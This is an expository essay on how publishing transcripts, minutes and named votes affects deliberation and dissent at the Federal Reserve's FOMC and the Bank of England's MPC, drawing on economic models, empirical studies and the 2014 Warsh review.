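Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, worked out when this would happen. In their model, three members decide whether to change the interest rate, and each has formed a private view for or against a change. As in Visser and Swank's two-member committee, members do not know how competent they are but want to look competent. Outsiders never find out whether the decision was right. Two members are governors, who work in the same building in Washington, and the third is a Reserve Bank president, who works elsewhere.

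Suppose each of three members is competent with probability 1/2 and outsiders can read everything said in the meeting. If all three agree, outsiders put the probability that each is competent at 0.64. If they split two to one, that probability is 0.50 for each member of the majority and 0.17 for the dissenter.

If members said what they thought, publication would work perfectly in this model. Their reputations would depend on their statements, so they would have nothing to gain from distorting the decision. But they can also talk before the meeting.

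If the governors compare notes and find that they agree, they have lost nothing. If they disagree, they know that one of them will end up on the president's side and the other alone, but not which. Each can expect a reputation of 0.33 if they disagree openly. If they take the same position instead, the president will either agree with both (0.64) or disagree with both (0.50), so each can expect 0.57. This lowers the president's expected reputation from 0.50, when an open split leaves one governor on his side, to 0.40.

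These figures assume that outsiders suspect nothing. Once outsiders know about the pre-meeting, they allow for it, and on average nobody's reputation improves. Suppose a rate change is justified only if all three members privately favour it. Governors who disagree with each other should then oppose the change together, so outsiders learn that joint opposition may conceal a split, while joint support suggests real agreement. Governors can expect a reputation of 0.57 if they support the change and 0.44 if they oppose it, so they are tempted to support changes they ought to oppose. (The working paper slightly understates one of the values behind the 0.44, but this does not affect the argument.)

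Whether the pre-meeting makes decisions worse depends on how much evidence a change requires. Suppose two favourable views out of three are enough. When the governors disagree, the president's view should decide the outcome. But if they have already agreed to oppose the change, his view no longer counts, and the committee leaves the rate alone when it should have changed it. In the example this happens in 3 cases out of 16. The same three people meeting in secret would not make this mistake, because either decision would reflect equally well on them.

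The comparison is closer if a change requires three favourable views. A closed committee is tempted to make an unjustified change whenever two of the three favour it. With a pre-meeting, the temptation is less common because it arises only when the governors disagree and the president is in favour. But the governors give in to it more often, and do so even when they care less about their reputations. The closed committee therefore does better when members care moderately about their reputations, and the pre-meeting does better when they care a great deal. Swank and colleagues conclude that publication does not raise welfare if it shifts the discussion elsewhere, but their comparison allows for cases in which welfare rises.

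In the model, publishing the transcript improves accountability little. If all three members attend the pre-meeting, the transcript shows only agreement. If the president is left out, outsiders can see when he and the governors differ, which tells them something about everyone's ability, but they never see the governors disagree with each other. Swank and colleagues assume the president's exclusion rather than derive it from the model, because the governors are together in Washington and the presidents are spread across the country.

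### Dissent among governors and presidents

Swank and colleagues looked for this pattern in Meade's data on the FOMC. They compared the 32 meetings of 1989–92 with the 32 meetings of 1994–97, leaving out 1993, and counted only voting members. The figures for presidents below are Swank and colleagues' totals minus their figures for governors.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced dissents, governors | 17 | 5 |
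| Voiced dissents, presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Formal dissents, governors | 16 | 2 |
| Formal dissents, presidents | 19 | 11 |
| Voiced dissent, then voted with Greenspan, governors | 9 | 3 |
| Voiced dissent, then voted with Greenspan, presidents | 18 | 13 |

Disagreement fell in both groups, but far more among the governors, who could easily meet beforehand. This is what the model predicts.

Swank and colleagues also point to the last two rows. Fewer members argued against Greenspan and then voted with him, which they take as a sign that speech and votes had converged. But total voiced dissent had fallen by nearly half, and the share of it that ended in a vote for Greenspan's proposal was 56% in the earlier period and 59% in the later one. Members who voiced dissent were therefore no more likely than before to vote as they had spoken.

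The fall in formal dissent is harder to interpret. The Fed published members' votes in both periods, so the release of transcripts did not make a vote against the chairman more visible. Pre-meetings could still explain the fall, because governors who have already agreed on a position have no reason to vote against it. But new appointments, Greenspan's growing authority, or anything else that brought the governors' views closer together would have the same effect. The table does not follow the same people over time, and with numbers this small, the departure of two or three persistent dissenters could account for much of the drop from 16 to 2.

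Swank and colleagues doubt another possible explanation, that members disagreed less because the decisions had become easier. The committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one, and seven of the later changes were increases, some of which the Clinton administration disliked. It also departed more often from the leaning it had announced at the previous meeting (eight times against five). Its rate was more often outside the range suggested by Taylor rules, which are formulas for setting interest rates from inflation and the state of the economy. This is reasonable evidence that the committee still had difficult choices to make, but weaker evidence that members had as much to disagree about, because they could agree on an unusual choice.

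### Meetings before the meeting

Laurence Meyer, who served as a governor from 1996 to 2002, described the pre-meetings in his memoir *A Term at the Fed*, which Swank and colleagues quote. Greenspan visited the other governors before FOMC meetings to make sure he had the votes for his proposal. He later gave up these visits and used the Board's Monday meeting, a day before the full committee met, to tell the governors which way he was leaning. The Reserve Bank presidents did not take part in the Monday discussions, which Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's meeting, where members delivered prepared presentations.

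Meyer's account fits the transcripts, in which members made longer statements and asked fewer questions after 1993. It is good evidence that governors did some of their real arguing before the recorded meeting, but weak evidence that publication was the reason, because Meyer arrived three years after the disclosure and could not compare the two periods. As Meyer describes it, Greenspan's purpose was to secure votes, which a chairman needs to do whether or not transcripts are published. The federal open-meetings law of 1976 also gave Board members a reason to talk one to one.

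Displacement does not seem to fully explain why newer members spoke less. Hansen and colleagues found a stronger effect among the presidents alone, who did not attend the Board's Monday meeting. If newer members spoke less only because the Board had moved its arguments to that meeting, the effect should have been weaker without the governors, so the result looks more like conformity.

Presidents could still talk to governors by telephone. In *Central Banking with Many Voices*, Vissing-Jorgensen (2019) summarises a study she co-wrote of the calendars of five governors, including three chairs, between 2007 and 2018. Of about 29,000 appointments, some 1,500 were calls or meetings with Reserve Bank presidents, nearly all of them one to one. Only about 700 were FOMC meetings or other dealings with the committee. The calendars do not show what was discussed, and they start long after 1993, but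 they make it harder to assume that presidents had no private channel because they worked outside Washington. Hansen and colleagues' comparison would also miss displacement of debate if it affected newer and longer-serving presidents equally.

### Arguing through the press and the markets

Pre-meetings at least keep the discussion among members. Vissing-Jorgensen argues that Fed officials also compete with each other by giving information to reporters and to newsletters that sell policy news to investors. The committee dislikes surprising the markets, so an official who can shift market expectations before a meeting gains an advantage there. The most persuasive information, such as an internal forecast or news that a colleague is changing his mind, is usually confidential, so the official has to pass it on anonymously.

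Her model shows why this is hard to stop. Suppose one official wants an interest rate of 5%, another wants 4%, and they would normally settle on 4.5%. After a leak, they give equal weight to what they now want and what the markets expect. If only the first official leaks, and convinces the markets that the average preference is 5%, the rate ends up at 4.75%. The second official therefore leaks as well, the two leaks cancel out, and the markets expect 4.5%. If bad news then lowers both officials' preferred rates by half a point, they would like to set 4%, but they set 4.25% to avoid surprising the markets too much. Both would have been better off if neither had leaked, yet each has a reason to leak whatever the other does. When officials disagree only a little, or expect a lot of news before the next meeting, keeping quiet can also be an equilibrium.

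Leaks have long worried the committee's members. Vissing-Jorgensen found 114 FOMC documents from 1948 to 2013 that discuss them, 64 of which concern actual or suspected leaks. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Reserve Bank, resigned in 2017 after admitting his part in a 2012 leak to a newsletter. Vissing-Jorgensen also reports that stock prices rose more on some days when governors talked with Reserve Bank presidents, but this is only indirect evidence of leaks, since nobody observed the information reaching investors.

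Most of the chairs' complaints about leaks concern markets and the Fed's reputation, but some concern the discussion itself. In 1980 Paul Volcker, then the chairman, warned members that they would end up "not talking very freely" if leaks continued, and in 1983 he restricted the policy discussion to committee members. After two leaks in December 1989, Greenspan said that "we're all going to start to shut down." The members believed at the time that no transcript would survive. Leaks could therefore discourage candour even in an officially secret meeting, and they revealed discussions within days rather than years. They also began long before 1993, so publishing the transcripts cannot be their main cause.

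Official disclosure can also change decisions without changing what members say. Between 1982 and 1993, the Fed made 62 of its 93 changes to its target interest rate between scheduled meetings. From 1994 to 2016, when it announced changes immediately, it made only 7 of 62 between meetings. Vissing-Jorgensen infers that officials had become reluctant to act between meetings because an announcement would limit their options at the next one. If so, the Fed became slower to respond to news, but because of the prompt announcements, not the transcripts. A calmer economy may also have needed fewer urgent changes.

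### Estimating whether recommendations improved

Fewer dissents do not necessarily mean worse decisions. If members had been disagreeing because some were biased towards high interest rates and others towards low ones, less disagreement could be an improvement. To test whether decisions got worse, Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how often members recommended the right policy, using FOMC recommendations from 1970 to 2008.

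They simplified each recommendation to either tight or loose policy, and the economy to one of two states. Tight policy is right in a boom and loose policy is right in a recession. Some members are experts, who know the state and always recommend the right policy. The rest are strategic. They have imperfect information and policy leanings of their own, and they want outsiders to think that they are experts. A strategic member recommends tight policy if

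P(boom | s) ≥ π + Δ·R

P(boom | s) is how likely the member thinks a boom is, given the private information s. π measures the member's leaning. A member with π = 0.5 is unbiased, while one with π = 0.4 favours tight policy and recommends it even when a recession is somewhat more likely. Δ is how much the member cares about reputation. R is how much better the member expects to look after recommending loose rather than tight policy, and it can be negative.

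Both bias and concern for reputation can make a member favour tight policy, so a single period cannot separate them. The 1993 disclosure helps because it changed R. Before it, in the model, outsiders saw only the committee's decision, so a recommendation affected a member's reputation only if it tipped the majority. Afterwards they could see each recommendation. If the member's leaning and concern for reputation stayed the same, then

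Δ = (P_T − P_O) / (R_T − R_O)

P_O and P_T are how sure the member had to be of a boom before recommending tight policy, in the opaque period before the disclosure and the transparent period after it. R_O and R_T are the reputational gains in those periods. For example, if a member needed to be 40% sure before 1993 and 45% sure afterwards, while R rose from 0 to 0.01, then Δ is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and π is 0.40. This member leans towards tight policy but hides part of that leaning when outsiders can see it.

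The researchers estimate that the typical governor leans towards loose policy and the typical president towards tight policy. Governors are also better informed than presidents and care more about their reputations. The groups overlap, though, and about one president in six is better informed than the median governor. New members care more about reputation than longer-serving ones, which supports Hansen and colleagues' decision to use experience as a measure of career concerns.

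The researchers then used these estimates to simulate the whole period twice, once with publication and once without it. Publication made correct recommendations more likely in recessions and less likely in booms. After weighting these results by how likely each state was at the time, they found that publication raised the overall probability of a correct recommendation throughout the sample.

Most of the change in behaviour comes from mimicking, in which members hide their biases to look like experts. Without publication, members who favour tight or loose policy act on that preference almost as freely as if they didn't care about their reputations. Publication makes those who favour tight policy more willing to recommend loose policy, and vice versa. Members, especially the presidents, also lean somewhat against what outsiders expect, and publication strengthens this.

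The simulations also suggest that the presidents' greater attention to local unemployment after 1993 made decisions worse. When the researchers increased the differences between districts by 50%, members made more mistakes with publication but not without it. Simulated committees of only governors gave better recommendations than committees of only presidents, and publication widened the gap.

### What the result depends on

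The overall gain in accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Suppose, for illustration, that publication raises accuracy in recessions from 80% to 86% and lowers it in booms from 95% to 92%, and that the two states are equally likely. Accuracy then rises by 1.5 percentage points overall. But someone who thinks that loose policy in a boom is more than twice as harmful as tight policy in a recession would prefer secrecy. Safety regulators seldom regard approving something dangerous and refusing something safe as equally bad, so they need to know which mistake becomes more common before using the overall result as a guide.

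The model counts a recommendation as correct if it matches the state of the economy, which nobody observed directly. It infers that state from the staff's forecasts and the pattern of recommendations, not from later inflation or employment. If many members recommend tight policy, that counts as evidence of a boom. The inference assumes that members' recommendations are independent of each other once the state is known. Pre-meetings would break that assumption. If governors agreed on a line on Monday and repeated it on Tuesday, the model could count their coordination as several accurate judgements. If they did this more often after 1993, the effect of publication on decisions could look better than it was. The case that decisions improved is therefore weakest if Swank and colleagues are right that the debate moved to pre-meetings.

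Separating bias from reputation also requires that members' leanings did not change for other reasons. The researchers predict each member's leaning from characteristics such as career background, newness to the committee and, for presidents, the Reserve Bank they lead, rather than estimating it separately for each person. A president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank in the 1970s and one in the 2000s therefore have the same estimated leaning if their backgrounds match. But economists learned a great deal from the inflation of the 1970s, and officials of both kinds may have moved closer together because they came to agree about how monetary policy works. The model would attribute some of that agreement to publication.

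The model also partly assumes the reward for looking unbiased, because the experts whom members imitate have no biases. In the model, a president's audience can judge the economy by local conditions but cannot reward a member for being partisan, as bankers who always wanted high interest rates might.

A less important limitation is that the main model assumes the public saw only the decision before 1993, when it could also see formal votes. Iaryczower and colleagues therefore tested a version in which members vote publicly and are penalised for dissenting. This version correctly predicted 76% of the votes, and career concerns still had little effect on accuracy before 1993, apart from some losses, mainly under Volcker. The main model predicts 69% of individual recommendations, so it leaves much of members' behaviour unexplained.

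The model's most important omission is deliberation. Members receive their information privately and make their recommendations without learning anything from each other. Questions therefore have no value, and the model leaves out the loss when newer members stop asking them. It also assumes that members are equally well informed before and after publication, which excludes any benefit from better preparation. Evidence that members had given better advice after hearing each other argue, and did so less often once the transcripts became public, could reverse the result even if every estimate of their biases were correct.

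## The Bank of England's separation of private discussion from recorded decision

A committee that wants both free discussion and a public record could split its meeting in two. Members would first talk unrecorded, then argue for a decision on the record. The Bank of England has worked this way since 2015, on the advice of Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor. Warsh has chaired the Federal Reserve since May 2026, so the idea may now reach the FOMC.

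The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets UK interest rates. Five of its nine members are Bank officials, including the governor, who chairs it. The other four are outsiders whom the Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints. Each member has one vote, and the Bank publishes how each voted.

### The destroyed tapes

In March 2014 Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked MPC members why the Bank did not publish verbatim transcripts as the Federal Reserve did, according to LSE's *Warsh Review*. The Bank confirmed that it taped the meetings to help staff write accurate minutes, and deleted the tapes once the minutes were out. As a result, nobody would ever read a transcript of the MPC's response to the financial crisis. The deletions had been public knowledge since at least 2012, as City A.M.'s *Why you’ll never see the Bank of England’s meeting transcripts* pointed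 out, but few people seem to have noticed. On 30 April 2014 the Bank announced in *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* that Warsh would review the practice.

Unlike the Federal Reserve in 1993, the Bank had no old transcripts to release, so it could only decide what to do about future meetings.

The Bank already looked very open by the usual measure, an index devised by the economists Sylvester Eijffinger and Petra Geraats. Warsh (2014) used this index in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*. The Bank got full marks for openness about how it reached decisions, because the index counts minutes and votes but not transcripts.

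### Inquiry and advocacy

Warsh interviewed everyone who had served on the MPC since 2007 and listened to tapes of its meetings. He took his main distinction, between inquiry and advocacy, from the management scholars David Garvin and Michael Roberto. In inquiry, people are still working out what they think. They share what they know, test each other's assumptions, consider several answers and ask questions. In advocacy, each person has settled on an answer and selects evidence to support it.

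The MPC's two-day meeting seemed to divide into discussion and decision. On Wednesday afternoon about fifteen people, including a Treasury representative and a few staff, discussed the economy topic by topic in a small room. Members proposed explanations for puzzling data, argued about them and often dropped them. On Thursday morning each member spoke for five to ten minutes, usually from a written statement, and then voted. The deputy governor for monetary policy always spoke first and the governor last.

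Warsh argued that publishing a transcript of the first day would make members less willing to think aloud. He saw much less risk in publishing the second day's transcript after a long delay, because most members had made up their minds by that day.

He mentions in a footnote that the governor began the meetings he listened to by reminding members that the reviewer would hear the recordings. This weakens his observations, because members knew an outsider would hear the free discussion that impressed him. Either they were on their best behaviour or such a listener does not inhibit them much. One confidential reviewer is a much smaller audience than the public, so their free discussion does not show that transcripts would be harmless. But his case for a chilling effect therefore depends mostly on evidence from the Federal Reserve.

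Some of that evidence was his own experience. Warsh sat on the FOMC from 2006 to 2011 and believed that publication, along with members' deference to the chairman, had contributed to weaker discussion and more prepared speeches. He also relied on Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey of the London School of Economics, who had found that set-piece speeches became more common at the FOMC. She thought publication was a possible cause but noted that the timing did not fit the 1993 disclosure well. Warsh disclosed that she was married to Andrew Bailey, then a deputy governor of the Bank and now its governor.

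### What the Bank agreed to record

The Bank of England (2014) accepted Warsh's recommendations the day it published his review. He had proposed publishing transcripts of the decision stage after five to ten years, and the Bank chose eight years, starting with the meeting of March 2015. It agreed to publish the main staff papers with the transcripts, to write fuller minutes of the first day's debate and to have a team of senior officials oversee the records. Warsh also wanted the Bank to publish a short explanation of every decision the day it was made, with each member's vote. The Bank went further and promised to publish the full minutes with the decision, instead of two weeks later.

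Warsh also advised holding eight meetings a year instead of twelve, to give members and staff more time to think. The Bank could not make this change alone because the law then required a meeting every month. Its calendar for 2026 has eight decisions.

To have the minutes ready in time, the Bank divided the meeting into three stages spread over a week.

| Stage | Day | What members do | What outsiders can read |
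|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Thursday | Discuss the economy | A summary in the minutes, without names |
| Policy discussion | Monday | Explain their views and say how they expect to vote | A summary in the minutes, and a transcript after eight years |
| Decision | Wednesday | Confirm or change their votes | Named votes the next day, and a transcript after eight years |

Warsh recommended that the Bank neither transcribe nor tape the deliberation stage. The reform therefore created one record but ended another, the tape of the first day, which staff could play back when they were unsure what someone had said. Now staff have only their notes and any challenges members make to the draft. Under the procedure Warsh described, members went through the minutes line by line before publication. This protects members from being misquoted, but if they all prefer to leave out an argument, no recording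 exists to show that anyone made it.

Warsh wanted the lag to be long enough for members to change their minds without seeming inconsistent, but short enough that they would still care what readers thought. British business cycles had lasted about six years on average and financial cycles about thirteen, while MPC members had served for about five. Few members will still be in office when the Bank publishes their words eight years later, because an external member can serve for at most six years and a governor for at most eight. The transcripts can affect members' later reputations, but Parliament can rarely use them to question someone who still sets interest rates.

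### What the first transcripts contain

In 2014 The Independent expected the first transcripts in March 2023. The Bank released them and the staff papers, with a few redactions, on 11 January 2024 (Bank of England, *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation*, 2024). Like the Federal Reserve, it releases transcripts one calendar year at a time, so the March 2015 transcript took nearly nine years to appear.

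The meeting of 1 June 2015 was the first in the new format. In the Bank of England's *Transcript of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting on Monday 1 June 2015*, Mark Carney, then the governor, asks members to say how they intend to vote and says he will ask for confirmation on Wednesday. Ben Broadbent, a deputy governor, then speaks for about a thousand words on America, China, Europe and Britain. Carney thanks him and calls on David Miles and then Kristin Forbes. Nobody asks any of the three a question. Forbes opens with a story about President Ford's 1974 campaign against inflation and returns to it at the end, where she mistakenly calls him "President Forbes" and the others laugh.

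The speakers often mention earlier discussions. Broadbent credits Forbes with a point about American growth that she had made the week before. Miles says the committee has discussed at some length how high interest rates will eventually need to go, and that he increasingly thinks it is higher than markets expect. Readers learn his view, but not which colleague's argument moved him or who disagreed. Miles also asks for the minutes to include his point that the MPC need not wait for the Federal Reserve before raising rates, so he was partly addressing the people who would read them two weeks later.

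After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, Carney and another member, Martin Weale, used the recorded stage to debate what message a split vote would send to investors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney sought near-zero rates after Brexit, new transcripts show* (2025). Concern about how disagreement looks from outside also drives the conformity effect, but Carney and Weale were concerned about markets rather than their own reputations.

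None of this shows whether the rule worked. The Bank destroyed its earlier tapes and has not recorded the deliberation stage since the reform, so researchers cannot compare discussions before and after it, as they did at the Federal Reserve. The June 2015 transcript reads like a series of speeches, but Warsh had described the second day in much the same way before the Bank agreed to publish anything. Researchers could still check whether members ask fewer questions over the years, or change their votes less often between Monday and Wednesday. They could also compare the minutes from before and after 2015, but neither method would show how the private discussion had changed.

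### Whether the two stages can be kept apart

Members can still be undecided when the recorded stage begins. Warsh noticed that some occasionally wanted to hear their colleagues on the second day before voting. The new timetable may have made this more common, because it leaves four days between the deliberation and the policy discussion. In the Bank of England's *Transcript of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting on Monday 3 August 2015*, the chief economist begins by reviewing data released since the staff briefing, including strong American growth and weak American wage figures. A member whose view shifts because of such news must either think aloud on the record or telephone a colleague over the weekend.

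Members also have good reason to do their thinking early. A doubt raised on Thursday reaches colleagues while they are still undecided, and the minutes will not name the person who raised it. By Monday, most members have written their statements, and any doubt a member raises will eventually appear under their name. Over time, members will probably move anything tentative to Thursday and leave only finished arguments for Monday. The rule can't prevent this because it determines which meetings staff transcribe, not what members say in them.

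Publishing the minutes with the decision also makes it harder for members to change their minds late. The minutes come out the day after the final vote, so staff have to draft them from the voting intentions members gave on Monday. If a member votes differently on Wednesday, staff have to rewrite the minutes overnight. That seems a small obstacle for a member with strong new evidence, but it may discourage one with a slight doubt.

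The Centre for Macroeconomics, which surveyed leading UK economists about the plans, cites early criticism from Charles Goodhart and from Barry Eichengreen and Petra Geraats. Geraats had helped devise the index on which the Bank scored so well.

### An official place for unrecorded debate

The private stage does officially move deliberation off the record. Warsh predicted that if the Bank televised the MPC, members would hold informal meetings beforehand and real deliberation would disappear from view. His solution was to give members an approved place to talk without a transcript.

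An approved private meeting has advantages over a secret one. In Swank and colleagues' model, pre-meetings can damage decisions because two governors settle on a position without the third member. All nine MPC members attend the deliberation stage, so each can influence the others. Staff also attend and must summarise the arguments for the public. Members have less reason to meet in smaller groups first, because the full committee can already talk off the record.

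The size of the committee may matter as much as the recording. Warsh wrote that FOMC members did not try to avoid the transcripts, but that with nineteen participants and about sixty staff in the room, some conversations naturally took place in twos and threes. If he is right, much of the Federal Reserve's informal discussion would continue even without transcripts, and the MPC avoids some of it because it is small.

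The MPC also disagrees openly more often than the pre-meeting model would suggest. At about half of its meetings up to 2014, at least one member voted against the majority, which would not happen if members used their private discussions to agree on a common front. The MPC's tradition that each member answers for his or her own vote may have made disagreement respectable. If so, a committee without that tradition could not expect the same result from copying the Bank's timetable.

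Outsiders never see most of the dissent voiced during deliberation. Suppose a member argues on Thursday that the committee is neglecting a risk, finds no support and votes with the majority the following week. The minutes may mention the risk, but they won't record who raised it or how forcefully. The transcript will attribute the objection to the member only if he or she repeats it on Monday. Someone looking for mission drift twenty years later could see that the committee stopped mentioning the risk, but not whether the last member to raise it had left, changed their mind or given up.

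Warsh did not want to extend even this much openness to the Bank's other two policy committees. One supervises individual banks and insurers and relies on their confidential data. The other, the Financial Policy Committee, guards against unlikely but severe financial crises. He observed that if its members do their jobs well, the crises they fear most will usually not happen. He also thought the committee was too new for this openness, and recommended revisiting the question after three to five years.

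This caution fits Prat's argument, but it leaves the public with the least detailed record of the committee that is hardest to judge by its results. Both committees also aimed for consensus, so outsiders lacked the named votes that partly make up for the MPC's private discussion. An AI custodian would resemble the Financial Policy Committee more than the MPC.

### Named votes, anonymous votes and individual reasons

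Other central banks have made different choices about attribution. Since 2025 the Reserve Bank of Australia has published how many members voted each way, but not their names. The European Central Bank publishes accounts of the arguments made in its discussions without naming who made them, and it does not publish votes. Warsh recorded in 2014 that the ECB planned to begin these accounts the following year, while keeping its full minutes closed for thirty years.

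The earlier example of a three-member committee helps show the effect of an anonymous tally. Each member's reputation was 0.64 after a unanimous vote. After an open split, it was 0.50 for each member of the majority and 0.17 for the dissenter. If outsiders see only the tally of a split vote, they have to give every member the average, 0.39. Anonymity therefore reduces the dissenter's loss from 0.47 to 0.25 but raises each majority member's loss from 0.14 to 0.25, leaving the total unchanged. Under a rule like Australia's, a member would find it easier to dissent, but the others would have more reason to talk him out of it beforehand.

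Anonymity may be more valuable at the European Central Bank, whose council includes the heads of national central banks. Governments and newspapers at home could press them to vote for the national interest if their votes were published by name. Something like this may have happened at the Federal Reserve, where Reserve Bank presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts once they knew their remarks would become public.

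In November 2025, when the Bank of England's rate-setting committee voted five to four to leave rates unchanged, its minutes began to include a paragraph from each member (Davis, 2025, *BoE Review*). Davis, a market analyst, used the paragraphs to identify Andrew Bailey as the member who had found the decision closest, then assessed whether he would support a cut in December. Journalists now quote the paragraphs within hours of publication. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England policymakers set out views on rates outlook*, reported the chief economist's case for a rise from the June 2026 minutes.

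These paragraphs give the public each member's reasons immediately instead of after eight years. They probably also make the eventual transcript less informative, since members already have to prepare a public version of their argument and may read it out at the meeting. The paragraphs make only the advocacy stage more open, and outsiders learn nothing more about who said what in the deliberation stage.

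### Warsh's plans for the Federal Reserve

On 17 June 2026, Warsh announced a review of how the Federal Reserve works (Derby, 2026, *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*). On 9 July, the Federal Reserve (2026) named the leaders of five task forces. The communications task force will review how the Fed conveys its "policy deliberations and decisions amid uncertainty". Its leaders are Peter Fisher, a business-school professor, Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank, and Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England for part of the period when the Bank destroyed its tapes.

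Warsh first changed what the Fed tells markets. The committee's post-meeting statement shrank from 341 words to 132. He did not submit his own economic projections in June, and according to Business Standard's *A new US Fed*, he believes that policymakers can become prisoners of their own words. *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces* (Cortright, 2026) reported that he also declined to commit to holding press conferences after meetings.

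A central bank could stop hinting at its next move while releasing fuller records of its past meetings. A forecast of next year's interest rate can constrain the committee, because investors act on it and members then hesitate to disappoint them. A transcript published five years later has no such effect. A report from the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and economists, takes a similar approach. King belonged to the group that worked on it. According to the Group of Thirty's *G30 report calls for changes to Federal Reserve's communication*, the report recommends that the Fed give guidance about future rates only when rates are near zero, but also that it consider publishing detailed staff forecasts.

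In 2014, Warsh advised the Bank to explain every decision immediately, in about half a dozen paragraphs, including how its committee would respond to economic developments. This advice does not suggest that he wants central banks to say as little as possible. The Fed's new statement is much shorter than the explanation he recommended to the Bank. If it gives fewer reasons, outsiders will depend more on the minutes and transcripts to understand why the Fed acted.

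The July announcement does not change or mention the minutes or the transcripts, and it sets no deadline for the task forces, which are to report to the FOMC. Robert Hetzel, a former economist at the Richmond Reserve Bank, has called for the Fed to release transcripts sooner. That would let Congress question more members while they are still in office, but by Warsh's earlier reasoning it could also make them reluctant to abandon recent positions.

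Another proposal is for the Fed to hold fewer rate-setting meetings and add separate discussion sessions. This would resemble the Bank's arrangement, especially if the Fed did not transcribe those sessions. In the Fed's own transcripts, however, Hansen and colleagues found signs of better preparation in the economic discussion after 1993, while the clearest fall in questions came in the policy discussion. This gives some reason to hesitate, because keeping the economic discussion private and publishing the policy discussion would end publication where it seems to have done some good and continue it where it seems to have done harm.

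Warsh could reply that the two institutions divide their meetings differently. FOMC members prepare their remarks on the economy in advance, whereas MPC members discuss the economy freely and then read prepared remarks about policy. On his reasoning, the Fed should keep whichever part of its meeting is still spontaneous off the record. But members could respond to recording by bringing prepared statements to any recorded session, which would give the Fed grounds to move more and more of its discussion off the record.

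## What published dissents cost the dissenter and tell outsiders

A vote against the decision reaches the public the same day, years before the transcript does. On 28 October 2026 the FOMC voted 10–2 to keep its interest rate between 3.75% and 4%. In its statement the committee named the two members who objected, governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland president Beth Hammack, and added that both wanted a rise of a quarter point, as Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, reported. (The headline overlooks September 2002, when governor Edward Gramlich and Dallas president Robert McTeer both voted for a cut.)

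The statement gives only the dissenter's preference. Some dissenters publicly explain their votes a few days later, and the minutes come out after three weeks. Dissents at regulatory commissions usually contain more. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, vote on particular cases and rules, and a commissioner who is outvoted can publish a signed statement of reasons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its members' written votes.

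All nineteen FOMC participants can voice disagreement, but only the twelve voting members can formally dissent. When the committee cut rates in December 2025, a few voters objected, but a much larger group of non-voting presidents also signalled opposition, according to Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025). Members also cast a single vote on the whole package, so a dissenter may object to only part of it. In April 2026, three presidents accepted the interest rate but voted no because the statement hinted at future cuts, as Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026) explains.

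### How much disagreement the votes leave out

Tsang and Yang (2024) found in *Agree to Disagree* that 6.93% of FOMC votes between 1976 and 2018 were dissents. Disagreement was much more common than dissent. For *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) read the records of 1966 to 1990 and found that about 18% of participants ended the discussion preferring a rate at least a quarter point away from the committee's choice, and about 10% preferred one at least half a point away. The shares were nearly the same among voters alone, yet voters dissented only 8% of the time, so more than half of the voters who disagreed by at least a quarter point must have voted yes.

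In May 1998, for example, Boston president Cathy Minehan told the committee that the strong economy and frothy financial markets called for tighter policy. The committee left rates unchanged, and she voted for the decision.

Tsang and Yang tried to measure this hidden dissent automatically. They collected 3,950 records, each pairing what one voting member said at a meeting with how they voted, and discarded sentences without economic terms. A language model turned each remaining sentence into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. A neural network then compared the member's sentences with the chair's, because chairs consistently vote for the decision. It produced a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the member's remarks resemble those of someone who votes no. Tsang and Yang classify members who score high but vote yes as hidden dissenters.

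"No" votes were so rare that the researchers had to repeat them in the data until there were as many as "yes" votes. On records not used in training, the program predicted 84.2% of votes correctly when the two kinds were balanced and 78.4% in their natural proportions. Guessing "yes" every time would have scored above 90% on the natural sample but found no dissent. If "no" votes made up their usual 6.93% of that sample, the program's two accuracy figures imply that it identified about 91% of "no" votes but also wrongly flagged about 23% of "yes" votes.

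Those flagged yes votes are the hidden dissent the researchers were looking for, but they also count as the program's errors. Its accuracy rate therefore doesn't show whether a flagged member held back an objection or merely talks like a dissenter, so the measure needs outside checks. Tsang and Yang found that the average score at a meeting rises with inflation and falls with unemployment, while votes show no clear relation to either. The average score is also higher when members' anonymous forecasts of interest rates or the economy vary more. This is good evidence that the score tracks real disagreement from meeting to meeting, but weaker evidence about any one member. The score may also miss some disagreement after 1993 if, as Meade and Stasavage found, members voiced less of it once they expected publication.

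### What a dissenter loses inside the committee

Howes and colleagues wanted to know why members who often disagree rarely vote no. They covered 268 meetings. At least two assistants read each record, a third settled differences, and the researchers made the final classification. Staff had set out options before each meeting, usually three, and members often named one of them, so the researchers could look up the interest rate attached to "alternative C", for example. This gave them 3,008 numerical preferences.

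The researchers stopped at 1990 because they believe publication changed the later discussions. They assume that members in the period they studied did not expect their discussions to be read, although the Memorandum of Discussion was still in use until 1976.

They then estimated how closely decisions followed each person's wishes. If the chair wanted a rate change one point larger, the committee's actual change was on average 0.82 points larger. The figure was 0.42 for governors (counting the New York president as one), 0.39 for other presidents with a vote and 0.34 for presidents without one. The small gap between the last two could easily be due to chance, so a vote seems to have added little to a president's influence. The chair's figure probably overstates his power, because Greenspan sounded out the governors before he made a proposal. A chair who proposes only what the committee will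 accept will appear to get everything he wants.

Being a full percentage point away from the average preference raised a member's chance of dissenting by only about six percentage points. The chairman mattered more. Members were nearly twelve points more likely to dissent under William Miller, who chaired the committee in 1978 and 1979, than under William McChesney Martin.

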